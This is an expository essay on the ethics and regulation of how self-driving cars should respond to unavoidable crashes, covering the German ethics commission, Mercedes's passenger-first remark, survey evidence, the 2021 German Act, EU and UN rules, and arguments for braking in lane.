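Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld have a more basic objection, which no distribution of risk would resolve. They hold that the right to life doesn't allow comparisons between one life and another, or even between one life and seventeen injuries. An optimising program has to add up lives and injuries and trade them off, which in their view ignores the separateness of persons. They illustrate this with the film *I, Robot*, in which a robot rescues a man with a 45 per cent chance of survival and leaves behind a girl with an 11 per cent chance, and the man believes a human being would have known better.

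On this point they are stricter than the commission, which prefers injury to death and so compares one person's life with other people's injuries. Their view is hard to apply to a car that must take one path or another. Always braking in its lane would avoid comparing lives, but it might kill one person when a slight swerve would have broken someone else's wrist. The two writers accept that respect for rights leaves some dilemmas unresolved. They also claim that driver assistance could provide all the safety benefits of automation without removing the driver's responsibility. This empirical claim is doubtful, since a driver with assistance can still be drunk or asleep.

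### Every killing a wrong

The commission argues that programming cars to minimise casualties could be justified, but it refuses to conclude that a car may sacrifice one person to save several. It classifies every killing or serious injury by an autonomous vehicle as "wrong without exception". It adds that nobody may be obliged to sacrifice themselves for others, even if that is the only way to save them.

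These statements can be partly reconciled. A death may be a wrong to the victim even though the engineer who wrote the software did nothing punishable. Hilgendorf has defended this kind of solution elsewhere, using the legal idea of permitted risk. Society allows dangerous but useful activities such as driving, and someone who takes all reasonable care doesn't commit a crime just because harm results. The commission's remarks about airbags apply the same reasoning.

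Wörner argues in *Der Weichensteller 4.0* ("the switchman 4.0") that permitted risk doesn't resolve a true dilemma. Her objection is plausible, because permitted risk normally covers the danger that remains after every reasonable precaution. But when a car turns towards one person to save five, the precaution itself creates the danger to that person.

Wörner, a professor of criminal law, treats the programmer as a modern version of Welzel's switchman. Like the switchman, the programmer has no legal justification for choosing the smaller number of deaths. But the law can't excuse the programmer as it may excuse the switchman, because the programmer works at a desk and faces no emergency.

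Other German lawyers have looked for a solution. Thomas Weigend thinks that the programmer faces conflicting duties of equal rank and may therefore fulfil either. Wörner denies that duties to refrain from killing conflict in this way. Günther Sander and Jörg Hollering would rather prohibit autonomous cars, because they doubt that any program can handle dilemmas satisfactorily. Wörner advises anyone who dislikes her conclusion to reopen the basic questions of legal theory instead of adjusting criminal doctrine.

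Her comparison is weak because Welzel's switchman could lawfully leave the points alone, as he hadn't set the wagon rolling, whereas a programmer can't stand aside in this way. A car that stays in its lane is following instructions too. Wörner's position seems to require that staying on course is neutral, which is much disputed for driverless cars. Prohibiting a casualty-minimising program would also leave every road user in more danger if the program lowered everyone's risk equally.

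Other critics want the law to give more weight to the number of people at risk. Norbert Paulo and Lando Kirchmair, whose 2025 book Hölzer reviews, argue that the public has to decide whom cars should save and that most people want to protect the larger group. They cite a survey that let respondents choose to treat both sides equally, and report that 81.6 per cent still preferred to save more lives while 17.9 per cent chose equality. Hölzer checked the survey's supplementary data and found that the two figures appear to be reversed. If so, most respondents were closer to the commission's ban on offsetting than to a rule that counts victims. Neither result would show which rule is right, but the book relies heavily on the claim that most people prefer to save more lives.

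### Lives already in danger

The commission couldn't agree about cases in which several people are already in imminent danger and the only aim is to save as many innocent people as possible. It thought it reasonable to require the action that would lead to the fewest deaths, but reported that its discussions had not reached a satisfactory end and recommended further studies.

Suppose a car is sliding on ice towards six people queuing at a bus stop. It can still steer a little, so it can hit either the four people on the left or the two on the right. All six are already in danger, so steering right doesn't endanger anyone who was safe. A person standing on the verge, however, would be in danger only if the car turned towards her. A ban on offsetting could therefore protect her while allowing the car to hit the two people in the queue rather than the four.

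However, the two people on the right could object that they are in danger only in a loose sense. If the car would hit the four unless it steered, the two were going to survive, just like the person on the verge. Standing in the same queue as the likely victims doesn't obviously weaken their claim not to be hit. The distinction is clearest when the same person would die whichever path the car took, for example when the car will hit two people whatever it does and can only avoid hitting a third person.

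The hijacked aircraft poses a greater problem for the proposed exception. The passengers and the people in the tower are all innocent and in imminent danger, and shooting down the plane would result in the fewest deaths. Read literally, the exception would permit exactly what the Court prohibited, although the commission said that lawmakers should observe the judgment. The commission could avoid the contradiction by limiting the exception to programs written before anyone knows who the victims will be. But the exception would then depend on the argument from prior interest, and therefore on whether the program lowers the risk to the two people in the queue as much as everyone else's.

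## Mercedes's passenger-first statement and the person on the pavement

Eight months before the German commission published its rules, Christoph von Hugo, the Mercedes-Benz manager responsible for driver assistance and active safety, spoke to journalists at the 2016 Paris motor show. If at least one person can definitely be saved, he said, the car should "save the one in the car". Taylor (2016) reported the interview on 5 October in *Save the driver, says Benz*, and von Hugo's remark soon spread well beyond the motoring press.

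Von Hugo argued that sacrificing the passenger might save people outside the car, but crashes are complicated, and nobody knows what will happen to those people afterwards. If the only certainty is that one death can be prevented, he argued, preventing it comes first. He also expected the choice to arise rarely, because 99 per cent of the engineering work went into keeping cars out of such situations.

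The Register (2016) mocked Mercedes for putting the "squishy non-car-driving masses" last. Nyholm quotes a Business Insider headline saying that Mercedes planned to let its cars kill pedestrians. According to Jalopnik's *Now Mercedes Says Its Driverless Cars Won't Run Over Pedestrians*, the wealth of most Mercedes owners made matters worse, but a promise to sacrifice them for pedestrians would have put off buyers.

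Daimler, Mercedes's parent company, then said that the press had misquoted von Hugo and left out some of his words. Its official position was that neither programmers nor automated systems may weigh the value of human lives, and that it had made no decision in favour of occupants. Favouring one person over another would be illegal in Germany. Car and Driver, which had printed the remarks, told Jalopnik that it had not heard of any mistake.

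The correction is better evidence of the company's official position than of how its cars would behave. If engineers assign a high penalty to hitting walls and trees, the car will often protect its passenger by endangering a pedestrian, even if nobody at the company decided to favour passengers.

### How much a car knows about its passenger

Morris (2016), in *Mercedes-Benz's Self-Driving Cars Would Choose Passenger Lives Over Bystanders*, found von Hugo's reason more broadly compelling than the commercial one. A car does have more control over what happens inside it than outside, but the passenger also has a seat belt, airbags and a crumple zone, so he will often survive a crash that seems to sacrifice him.

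Suppose that hitting a wall carries a 5 per cent risk of death for the passenger, while braking in the lane carries a 40 per cent risk for a pedestrian. In a hundred such crashes, a car that always protects its passenger saves about five passengers and kills about forty pedestrians. Uncertainty is no reason to prefer this result, because both outcomes are uncertain and the pedestrian's estimated risk is higher. A car programmed to give its passenger extra weight would still hit the wall, unless it weighted the passenger's life more than eight times as heavily as the pedestrian's.

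Von Hugo's argument is stronger when the alternative to hitting a pedestrian is driving off a cliff, because the passenger would almost certainly die and the pedestrian might still jump clear. But here too, the case for protecting the passenger rests on estimates of who is likely to survive, and the same reasoning would equally support protecting the pedestrian if she were the one facing certain death.

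### A rule about roles

Engineers know when they design a passenger-first rule that everyone it harms will be outside the car. In that sense the rule selects victims by description, although it doesn't name anyone and isn't meant to kill anyone, since the passenger is just as safe if the pedestrian escapes. A casualty-minimising rule is less selective, because it sometimes favours the people inside the car and sometimes those outside.

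The German ban on distinguishing by personal features doesn't obviously cover roles such as passenger and pedestrian. Unlike age, these roles change whenever someone gets in or out of a car. If everyone rode and walked about equally, a rule that favoured passengers would favour each person for part of the day.

However, people who changed places like this would have little reason to want the rule. Suppose that in a region of a million people it saves ten passengers a year and kills fifteen pedestrians. If everyone shares both roles equally, each person's yearly risk of death rises by 1 in 200,000. If instead 100,000 people only ride and the other 900,000 only walk, each rider's risk falls by 1 in 10,000 and each walker's rises by 1 in 60,000. The rule appeals only to people who know they will usually be inside the car. Children, people who can't afford the cars and others who seldom ride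 in them will usually be outside, and their role as pedestrians is almost as fixed as a personal feature.

### What people would buy

A few months before von Hugo spoke, the journal Science published evidence that buyers want what he seemed to offer. For *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*, Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2015) ran six online surveys of 1,928 people in total between June and November 2015. They recruited US residents through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, and paid them 25 cents each. They excluded anyone who got an easy question about the traffic scene wrong, typically about a tenth of the sample.

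In the first survey (182 people), 76 per cent thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. On a scale from 0 (protect the passenger at all costs) to 100 (minimise casualties), the median answer was 85. Approval depended on how many pedestrians the sacrifice would save. In the second survey (451 people), 23 per cent approved of sacrificing the passenger to save one pedestrian.

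The third survey asked 259 people to imagine themselves in the car, some of them with a family member. Even with a relative aboard, they rated the sacrifice as moral on average. But their median likelihood of buying a car that would make this sacrifice was 19 out of 100, compared with 50 for one that would protect its passengers even if this killed ten or twenty pedestrians. In the fourth survey, 267 people divided 100 points among programs. A program that would kill its own passenger to save ten people received a median of 50 points for morality and 50 for use in other people's cars, but only 33 for use in a car they would buy.

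Participants didn't want the law to resolve this conflict. In the fifth survey (376 people), average support for legally requiring the sacrifice stayed below the midpoint in every scenario, although it was higher for self-driving cars than for human drivers. In the last survey (393 people), the median likelihood of buying a self-driving car was 59 without such a regulation and 21 with it.

Bonnefon and colleagues conclude that regulation might lead to more deaths by delaying a safer technology. Suppose, with invented figures, that driverless cars would save 1,000 lives a year once in general use, and that casualty-minimising programming would save ten more. If requiring that programming delayed the cars by one year, it would take a century to make up for the 1,000 lives lost to the delay. Even a pedestrian might then prefer passenger-first cars to a long wait for casualty-minimising ones.

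That is the best argument for passenger priority, and it treats the rule as a way of managing risk for everyone. But it depends on buyers refusing the alternative, so it is awkward for a buyer to make on his own behalf. The surveys are also weak evidence of what he would do, because they asked people about their intentions right after showing them a crash in which their car would certainly kill them. The researchers warned that such early attitudes might not last. A passenger who hails a driverless taxi also doesn't buy the car, and may care more about the fare and the waiting time than about its crash response.

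### Self-protection and its limit

Germany's Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017) gave passengers some of the protection that buyers want. In section 1.7 of its report, it refuses to impose a predetermined duty on drivers or users to give up their lives for others, so protecting oneself doesn't automatically rank below protecting innocent people. But the section ends by repeating the last sentence of rule 9, under which those who take part in creating mobility risks must not sacrifice those who don't.

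These statements are consistent when a car is about to hit a fallen rock and could save its passenger only by mounting the pavement, where there is a pedestrian. The car must not steer at her. The passenger may die, but the rule doesn't require him to give up his life for her, because it only forbids the car from killing her to save him.

They are harder to reconcile if the car is already skidding towards the pavement and can miss the pedestrian only by going over a cliff. Sending it over the cliff seems to demand the sacrifice that the commission wouldn't require of a user, but letting it hit the pedestrian seems to sacrifice an uninvolved person. The conflict disappears if "sacrifice" covers steering towards someone but not failing to steer away. However, the commission doesn't say so, and people dispute whether a driverless car can merely allow a death.

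### One setting for everyone

Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller, who want the same crash settings in every car, would make minimising harm compulsory, even when that means harming the passenger. Hübner and White (2018) explain in *Crash Algorithms for Autonomous Cars* that this argument is based on self-interest. If owners may choose, each does better with a car that protects its occupants, whatever the others choose. People who would risk their lives for the greater good, but not for selfish drivers, will eventually choose the selfish setting too. The result is a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone ends up worse off than if all the cars had minimised harm.

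In a hypothetical case, two cars meet on a narrow bridge, one carrying four people and the other carrying one, and one car must go over the side. If both cars minimise harm, the car with one occupant goes over and one person dies. If both protect their occupants and chance decides which goes over, the expected number of deaths is 2.5. Someone equally likely to be in any of the five seats therefore has a one in five chance of dying if minimising harm is compulsory, and a one in two chance if both cars protect their occupants.

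Hübner and White compare this with an argument by the economist John Harsanyi. He imagined a person with an equal chance of occupying each position in society. Her expected utility would equal the average utility of all the positions, so if she were self-interested, she would choose whatever makes that average highest. Gogoll and Müller similarly argue from each person's wish to survive to a rule that minimises total harm.

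The argument depends mostly on the assumption of equal chances. A nurse who drives alone to every night shift isn't equally likely to be in any of the five seats, and she has the same complaint as the lone walkers whom a casualty-minimising program endangers. Gogoll and Müller can reply that she doesn't know which crash she will be in, but she knows she will probably be alone.

Another objection to the rule applies no matter who travels with whom. *No ethics settings for autonomous vehicles* rejects both personal and compulsory settings because each programs a car to choose one human life over another. Hübner and White object more narrowly. They would keep harm minimisation for people already involved in a crash, but they think a car must not draw in others, such as a pedestrian on the pavement or a guest in a roadside café. Gogoll and Müller leave open in a footnote whether their rule also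 covers pedestrians. Hübner and White argue that Gogoll and Müller can't consistently exclude bystanders, since any of us might be one. Self-interest alone would justify the survival lottery in the same way.

### Two meanings of "uninvolved"

Hübner and White offer two definitions of an uninvolved person without choosing between them. One follows Philippa Foot's distinction between killing and failing to help. On this definition, anyone who would be unharmed if the car did nothing is uninvolved. She has a right not to have the car steered into her, and this outweighs other people's right to be rescued, however many of them there are. This might forbid the car from swerving into an occupied neighbouring lane as well as onto the pavement.

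The other definition of "uninvolved" comes from an example by Judith Jarvis Thomson. A trolley is heading for five workmen who know the track is dangerous and earn extra pay for the risk. The mayor has invited a picnicker onto the side track and promised that it is safe. If the mayor is at the switch, Thomson thinks he should let the five die, because the picnicker has the stronger claim against him. On this view, a person is uninvolved in a car crash if she could reasonably expect to be safe where she was, hadn't chosen to enter traffic and gains nothing from the cars.

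The definitions give different results for a passenger, a jaywalker and a pedestrian on the pavement. The table compares two cars, one that will hit the jaywalker unless it steers away and one that is skidding towards the pavement. Each car can hit the jaywalker, hit the pedestrian or endanger its passenger by crashing into a wall.

| Person | By rights, car heading for the jaywalker | By rights, car skidding towards the pavement | By claims, in either crash |
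|---|---|---|---|
| Passenger | Uninvolved | Uninvolved | Involved |
| Jaywalker | Involved | Uninvolved | Involved |
| Pedestrian on the pavement | Uninvolved | Involved | Uninvolved |

Taken literally, the definition by rights protects the passenger in both crashes, because he is safe unless the car turns into the wall. This is much the same result as von Hugo's rule gives. The definition also stops protecting the pedestrian as soon as the car starts to skid towards her, which is hardly what anyone wants from a rule about bystanders.

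The definition by claims protects her regardless of how the skid began, and it fits the commission's wording better, since a passenger takes part in creating mobility risks and someone on the pavement doesn't. But it also has difficulties. A toddler who runs into the road hasn't knowingly accepted any danger. A woman on the pavement may have stepped out of a driverless taxi a minute earlier, so she does gain from the cars. A villager whose road has no pavement must walk in traffic. The most workable part of the definition is the reasonable expectation of safety, because it depends mainly on where a person is, which a car can often establish from a map and its sensors without knowing anything about the person's life.

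Hübner and White also expect such limits to make cars more predictable and more acceptable to the public. Other drivers can more easily anticipate a car that never leaves its lane for an occupied space than one that recalculates the smallest harm. The evidence on public opinion is less clear. According to Hübner and White, surveys on crash algorithms generally include only people who are on the road or stepping onto it, so the results don't show whether respondents would protect anyone else. But Faulhaber, Dittmer and colleagues (2017), in *Human decisions in moral dilemmas are largely described by Utilitarianism*, did test the pavement as a possible safe harbour. Participants driving a virtual car chose between two lanes. They generally spared the larger number of virtual people, and the other factors, including the pavement, had limited influence. Choices in a simulator don't settle which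 rule people would accept as citizens, or which rule is right, but these results give no support to the idea that the public already regards the pavement as off limits.

### Fault

A jaywalker and a pedestrian on the pavement differ in what they have done as well as where they are, and Kauppinen thinks this matters. In one of his cases, three students racing home from a party jump over a wall in front of a truck. The driver can't stop and can avoid them only by steering onto the footpath, where a man called Sven is walking back to work. Kauppinen thinks she must not, even though swerving would endanger one person instead of three, because it would be unfair to make Sven bear the risk of the students' fun.

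In a second case, misleading signs send three marathon runners off a closed course, and they jump over a barrier into traffic. They could not have known they were creating a danger. Kauppinen thinks their claims are as strong as those of Ned, who is walking nearby, so the driver should steer towards Ned. Hübner and White would presumably protect Ned if he is on a pavement, regardless of why the runners are in the road.

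Kauppinen calls a person liable if she voluntarily did something she could have known might create such a danger, and if she could have avoided doing it without unreasonable sacrifice. A liable person loses her right not to suffer the harm, and whoever controls the vehicle should normally shift the risk from innocent people to her. His account is partly contractualist, in that people who had a fair chance to avoid a danger have a weaker complaint about bearing it than people who had none.

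Kauppinen imagines Jerry, whose well-maintained car goes out of control and heads for Janey, who is sunbathing in a park. The car can only hit her or take Jerry into a ravine. Jerry isn't to blame, but he chose to travel in a machine that he knew could endanger others, so his car should by default put more of the risk on him, which reverses von Hugo's rule. Since Jerry's responsibility is slight, Kauppinen suggests a lottery, with perhaps a four in five chance that the car risks his life rather than Janey's. A human driver might be allowed to save herself by not steering away, but a programmer is a third party whose life isn't at stake.

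Alexander Hevelke and Julian Nida-Rümelin argue that someone like Jerry has done only what other users of driverless cars do, and is merely unlucky. Kauppinen replies that bad luck clears Jerry of blame but not of liability. Frances Kamm's view seems narrower because she ties greater liability to blame, so it could apply to a careless jaywalker but not to a careful passenger.

Kauppinen's conditions also make a passenger's liability depend on why he is travelling. He thinks a driver is fully excused if a heart attack victim has no other way to get to hospital, because the consequences of refusing to drive would be too serious. A blind man with no other way to get to work might have a similar excuse. To apply the principle fairly, the car would need information about why its passenger is travelling. A default that puts more risk on every user avoids this problem, but like von Hugo's rule,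 it treats people according to their role.

### Judging fault in a second

Kauppinen admits that current and near-future cars could not distinguish students fooling about from runners who have lost their way. Both groups jump over a barrier and ignore the traffic. Ricky, the truck driver in his example, recognises the students from their appearance and the time of year, a method few people would want a manufacturer to automate.

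Even a fairly good classifier would label many innocent people reckless. Suppose that a fifth of the people who suddenly appear in front of cars are reckless, and that the software classifies people correctly nine times out of ten. Out of 1,000 people, it would correctly label 180 as reckless and wrongly label 80 of the other 800 the same way. Almost a third of the people labeled reckless would be innocent, and they would have no chance to explain themselves before the crash.

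Engineers could instead have the car check whether a pedestrian is obeying the law, one of the factors in the Moral Machine survey. But someone can break a traffic rule without being responsible in Kauppinen's sense, such as a child chasing a ball or a person running from an attacker. Kauppinen suggests that human drivers might take over in places where cars often meet people on foot, although he expects this to lead to more accidents overall.

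John Harris's objection to machines that condemn people to death would remain even if the software never made a mistake. Nyholm reports that Harris also thinks such machines must not "punish" anyone, and no court would execute someone for jaywalking. Kauppinen answers that the students can be liable without deserving to die, because somebody has to bear the danger they created and it would be more unfair to put it on Sven.

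That is a good answer when the vehicle is already heading for the students, but Kauppinen's principle goes further. In another of his cases, two people push a third into the path of a car because of an insult, and he thinks the driver should turn towards the two if possible, although that endangers more people. The car would leave its path and steer at them because of what they had done. This isn't strictly a punishment, since the manoeuvre would succeed just as well if they jumped clear, but their families could understandably see it as one.

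Fault can play a smaller role, as a reason not to pass a danger on to someone else. A car that never steers onto an occupied pavement spares Sven without having to judge whether the students are at fault. It also spares Ned, and if Kauppinen is right about the marathon runners, sparing him is a mistake that could lead to two more deaths.

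## Germany's 2021 Act and the option of always braking

Germany's Autonomous Driving Act, which took effect in July 2021, amended the Road Traffic Act to let cars without a human driver operate in defined areas. A rule against steering onto an occupied pavement would have been simple enough to include, but parliament chose vaguer wording. Kirchmair (2023), in *How to Regulate Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars*, credits Germany with the first comprehensive law on such cars but doubts that other countries should copy its treatment of crashes.

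### What section 1e requires

Section 1e requires each car to have an accident-avoidance system that meets three conditions:

- It must aim to avoid and reduce harm.
- If the car can't avoid harming one legal interest or another (life, health or property, for example), the system must take account of their importance and put human life first.
- If human lives are at stake whichever way the car goes, the system must not give further weight to personal characteristics.

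The third condition is narrower than the ethics commission's rule 9, which banned distinctions by personal features in any unavoidable accident. Suppose a car at walking pace must bump into either a man of eighty or a man of thirty, and neither would die. Rule 9 forbids choosing by age, but the Act's third condition doesn't literally apply. The second condition might favour sparing the older man, because a fall would probably hurt him more.

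The table compares the commission's rules with the Act and with a decree of June 2022 that fills in its details.

| Commission's rules of 2017 | German law |
|---|---|
| Reduce harm, ideally to nothing (rule 2) | In the Act |
| Put human life before animals and property (rule 7) | In the Act, as a ranking of legal interests |
| No standard answer to a choice between lives (rule 8) | Absent |
| No distinction by personal features (rule 9) | In the Act, where lives are at stake either way |
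| No offsetting of victims (rule 9) | Absent |
| General programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable (rule 9) | Absent, beyond the general duty to reduce harm |
| Those who create mobility risks must not sacrifice uninvolved people (rule 9) | Absent from the Act; the decree has a weaker rule about passengers |

### Numbers and uninvolved people

The Act neither forbids nor expressly requires a program that turns away from five people and towards one. The number of people in a group isn't a personal characteristic of any of them, so the third condition doesn't rule out programming a car to count people. Most German legal scholars think the constitutional guarantee of dignity forbids offsetting one life against another regardless of the statute, even though its duty to reduce harm might seem to require counting. Kirchmair writes in one place that the Act doesn't address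 the question and in another that it rejects "utilitarian" solutions. He suspects parliament avoided the subject because the commission could not agree on it.

The decree contains what he calls the "Mercedes rule", a response to von Hugo's remark about saving the person in the car. If a car can keep its occupants out of mortal danger only by endangering other road users or uninvolved third parties, the protection of those people must not rank below that of the occupants.

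The decree gives a pedestrian less protection than the commission did. If the car that can avoid a fallen rock only by hitting a pedestrian on the pavement has four people aboard, a program that values all five lives equally and counts them would steer at the pedestrian. The last sentence of the commission's rule 9 forbids that, but the decree forbids only ranking the pedestrian below the people in the car. The decree also mentions other road users and uninvolved people together, so it doesn't help a car that must choose between three students in the road and a man on the footpath.

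Kirchmair thinks the law should settle such cases. If a car will hit five people unless it turns towards one, never turning kills five, choosing at random kills three on average, and always turning kills one. The state is responsible for abandoning the larger group if it prohibits the turn, and for killing the smaller one if it requires the turn. If the state says nothing, manufacturers decide, and he doubts that they will disclose their choices voluntarily. A survey he cites found that only Nuro, which builds delivery vehicles without passengers, had come close to explaining what its vehicles would do in a dilemma.

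He is right that if the law is silent, companies make the decision. It's less clear that a state must justify abandoning people in the same way as killing them. Reimer, defending the aircraft judgment, ranked the duty not to kill above the duty to protect.

Kirchmair looks for an answer in Article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects the right to life and obliges states to take reasonable precautions against lethal accidents. He thinks it probably neither forbids nor requires a program that saves the larger group. His most useful precedent is the *Finogenov* case, in which Russian forces had used gas to end a hostage-taking in a Moscow theatre. The European Court of Human Rights held that using the gas did not violate the right to life, partly because the hostages had a real chance of surviving it. People near a swerving car often have such a chance too. But he concedes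 that the gas, unlike a swerve, was also meant to help the people it endangered.

### Rules outside Germany

The European Union adopted a similar ban in August 2022. Annex II of Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, which governs the approval of fully automated vehicles, covers situations where a risk to one life or another is unavoidable. The car must not weigh people by personal characteristics or rank those outside it below those inside. Like the German Act, the regulation doesn't settle whether a car may turn towards a smaller group, but it requires "braking, evasive steering" or another suitable response to minimise risk.

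Under the EU regulation, a car's strategy should also take account of how vulnerable road users are. That presumably means treating a cyclist as more fragile than someone in a lorry. But a frail pedestrian is also more vulnerable than a sturdy one, and a car that detected and acted on the difference would come close to giving people different weight based on their physical condition.

UN Regulation 157 covers cars that keep their lane automatically but may ask a human to take over. Hölzer lists three conditions it places on swerving. The manoeuvre must be at least as safe as braking for the occupants and other road users. It must not cause a collision with anyone in the car's new path, or force a vehicle in the target lane to slow down more than it can manage. All three conditions concern the effects of the swerve, regardless of who the people are. They also come much closer than the German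 Act to settling whether a car may swerve into one person to save five, because they forbid swerving into anyone.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets a general standard instead. It requires ministers to draw up a statement of safety principles under which self-driving cars will be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. In the United States, Kirchmair found no federal or state rule on dilemmas when he wrote. Arizona, for example, only requires a driverless car to reach a condition that reduces the risk of a crash if its system fails.

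### The tyres' budget

A car that always brakes in its lane seems to need no rule about numbers, ages or pavements. Andrew Chatham, an engineer on Google's project, said in 2016 that the answer to these dilemmas is almost always to slam on the brakes. Davnall (2019) argues for that answer in *Solving the Single-Vehicle Self-Driving Car Trolley Problem*. She considers a well-maintained car that will hit something whether it brakes in a straight line or swerves, where neither obstacle is another vehicle.

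A car brakes and steers through its tyres. A rolling tyre grips better than a sliding one because the patch touching the road is momentarily at rest. Braking and steering share the limited force a tyre can exert before it slides. Since the two forces act at right angles, a standard approximation is that b² + s² can't exceed g², where b is the deceleration from braking, s the sideways acceleration from steering, and g the greatest total acceleration the tyres can provide.

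If a car's tyres can provide at most 8 metres per second squared of acceleration for braking and steering combined, a car travelling at 100 kilometres an hour that brakes in a straight line hits people 40 metres ahead at about 41 kilometres an hour. If it uses 5 metres per second squared for steering, it can brake at only about 6.2, and it hits anyone 40 metres ahead in the next lane at about 59 kilometres an hour. Research that Davnall cites found that a pedestrian is more than twice as likely to die when hit at 50 kilometres an hour as at 40.

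A swerving car may also skid or spin, which makes it harder for people to dodge. It may then hit something side-on, where a car protects its occupants less. She quotes a driver's risk of death in a 30 mph impact as 3 per cent from the front and 25 per cent from the side.

These facts make swerving worse than trolley cases suggest, but not always worse than braking. Suppose a car that brakes hits people at 41 kilometres an hour, when each has a 5 per cent chance of dying, and a car that swerves hits at 59, when the chance is 20 per cent. Braking into five people then means 0.25 expected deaths, and swerving into one means 0.20. A small chance of skidding into the five as well would make braking the better choice. With ten people in the lane, swerving would be clearly better if the car could count them.

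Davnall doubts that it can. Two people on the pavement may hide a third from sensors at a car's height. A car that swerves towards the roadside may hit children who have just jumped back out of the road, or a ditch hidden by grass. A person standing alone may be too frail to survive an impact that five athletes would survive. Gathering enough data to remove these doubts would mean constantly tracking pedestrians, which she rejects for privacy reasons. She concludes that a car should brake even if the roadside looks empty. On a bend, it should brake while following its lane, which is easier than it sounds because cars should already take tight corners slowly.

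She accepts that her argument is weaker when other vehicles are involved. Braking does little to protect a car when a lorry is coming straight at it. If a tarpaulin blows off the vehicle in front while a lorry follows too closely behind, braking as hard as possible may be worse than driving over the tarpaulin. For such cases she claims only that an emergency stop is good enough to be worth considering.

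### Places where people should be safe

Better sensors would weaken Davnall's argument but not Lawlor's (2021). In *The Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, Lawlor argues that a car should not swerve if doing so would put anyone else at risk, even if the bystander in the trolley case is permitted to pull the switch. Unlike Davnall, he would let the car swerve into a space that is actually empty.

In his main example, seven adults are waiting to cross a road. One sees a car coming, judges correctly that she has time, and runs to the far lane, which is clear. Five follow too late and end up in front of the car. The seventh stays on the pavement. The car can brake but still hit the five, swerve right and hit the woman who got across, or swerve left and hit the person on the pavement.

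If only numbers mattered, swerving left would be as good as swerving right. Most people find swerving left clearly worse, and Lawlor says this is because the seventh person is on the pavement. He calls places like pavements, crossings and traffic islands safe spaces, and extends the idea to anyone who is somewhere they are allowed to be. On that definition, the woman in the far lane is protected too, so the car should brake and hit the five.

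He uses two other cases to argue that the recklessness of the five doesn't explain this. In one, a freak gust blows two pedestrians into the road, and he still thinks the car must not mount the pavement and hit a third. In the other, a motorcyclist carrying a passenger jumps a red light, and a car can either hit the motorcycle or swerve into a cyclist riding lawfully alongside. The passenger is as innocent as the cyclist, but the motorcyclist was responsible for keeping the passenger out of danger, while the car is responsible for staying out of the cycle lane.

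A safe space limits what self-driving cars may do, but they don't have to defend it. If another car is veering towards pedestrians on the pavement, a self-driving car need not block it if doing so would harm its own passenger. Lawlor also counts the inside of a car as a safe space, so the car should not drive off a cliff to spare five people who have run into the road. Von Hugo reaches the same conclusion in this case, but Lawlor wouldn't let the car mount the pavement to save its passenger.

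Lawlor's hardest case involves a small risk. A lorry veers towards a self-driving car with five people aboard. If the car stays in its lane, there is a 90 per cent chance of a collision, in which each of the five would have a 40 per cent chance of dying. If it swerves, a pedestrian has a 1 per cent chance of dying. Staying means 1.8 expected deaths and swerving 0.01, yet Lawlor thinks the car should stay. He says only a negligible risk would be acceptable, and 1 per cent is far from negligible.

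Lawlor compares this with a surgeon who could save five patients by performing a procedure on a healthy man without his consent, with a 1 per cent risk of killing him. The surgeon must not do it, and Lawlor challenges anyone who would let the car swerve to explain the difference. One difference, as with the survival lottery, is that only the surgeon needs the victim's body. The passengers also have a much stronger complaint, because each faces a 36 per cent risk of death to spare someone else a 1 per cent risk. That imbalance is far greater than in the case of the ambulance on the busy street. Lawlor's limit is convincing when the swerve would probably kill the pedestrian, but much less so here.

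He also answers the objection that it is irrational to want a rule under which more people die. A rule that lowers the average risk of death may still leave careful pedestrians worse off, and protecting them may encourage people to take care. Someone who needs a transplant can also rationally vote against killing donors, since moral reasons count as well as self-interest.

### Engineering practice and public opinion

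Hölzer reaches the same default on engineering grounds. He works on the ethics of automated driving at Mercedes-Benz, but he wrote his December 2025 article as a doctoral student and says the views are his own. He argues that a swerve is justified only if the car can estimate the danger it would add and establish that this danger is acceptable. Other road users may react unpredictably, and the sensors may have missed some of them. If the car leaves the road, it may lose grip, roll over or hit something that causes a further accident.

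He thinks the German Act leads to the same conclusion as the UN conditions, because a swerve can't count as reducing harm unless the car can foresee its result well enough. This reading is plausible, but it makes the braking rule provisional, because he recommends braking until engineers can manage the uncertainties and leaves open what a car should do afterwards. A braking rule also suits manufacturers because, as Davnall notes, it gives them a reasonable legal defence. Their interest in the rule is a reason to want independent tests, though it doesn't make the engineering wrong.

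Hölzer was responding to *Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars* (2025), in which Paulo and Kirchmair hold that these cars force us to decide in advance who must die so that others live, and that the law should impose the public's answer. According to Hölzer, they would permit redirecting a car to avoid greater harm, but not using someone as a barrier. In their example, an empty car with failed brakes is heading for five pedestrians, and a traffic system could stop it only by steering a tiny car with one passenger into its path, which they would not allow.

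They judge a policy by how well it matches both public preferences and the main moral theories, and use human rights to break ties, rather than simply adopting the majority's view. On age, for example, respondents to the Moral Machine survey favoured the young, while 61.1 per cent in another survey preferred to treat all ages equally. Utilitarian theories favour the young, but Kantian ones forbid the comparison. The right not to suffer discrimination breaks the tie in favour of treating all ages equally.

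The Moral Machine data support their claim that most people want to save more lives. Being in the larger group raised the chance of being spared by 51 percentage points, while the preference for a car that stays on course had an effect of only 6 points. But the survey didn't let people refuse to choose. Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair (2024), in *The Use and Abuse of Moral Preferences*, describe two studies by Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray that did. In the first, with 2,352 people, 60 per cent chose to save more lives and 39.7 per cent chose to treat both groups equally. The equal option was the only one that didn't mention killing, so it may have sounded as if nobody would die. The second study, with 843 people, corrected the wording.

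Hölzer believes the book reversed the second study's figures. If he is right, the new wording raised support for equality on numbers from 39.7 to 81.6 per cent. The same wording lowered support for equality on age from 77.3 to 61.1 per cent. It would be odd for the same change to have opposite effects, which is some reason to trust the book's version, but only the original data can settle the question.

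Even a clear majority for equality would be hard to turn into a program. Paulo and colleagues point out that respondents may have taken equal treatment to mean ignoring personal features and staying on course, or choosing at random. Staying on course supports a braking rule, but choosing at random would send the car towards the smaller group half the time.

### Whether a braking rule chooses victims

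Engineers who adopt a braking rule know that their cars will hit people in the lane rather than people beside it. They know which group the rule will harm, though not which individuals, much as they would with a passenger-first rule. Paulo and Kirchmair regard even staying on course as a conscious decision.

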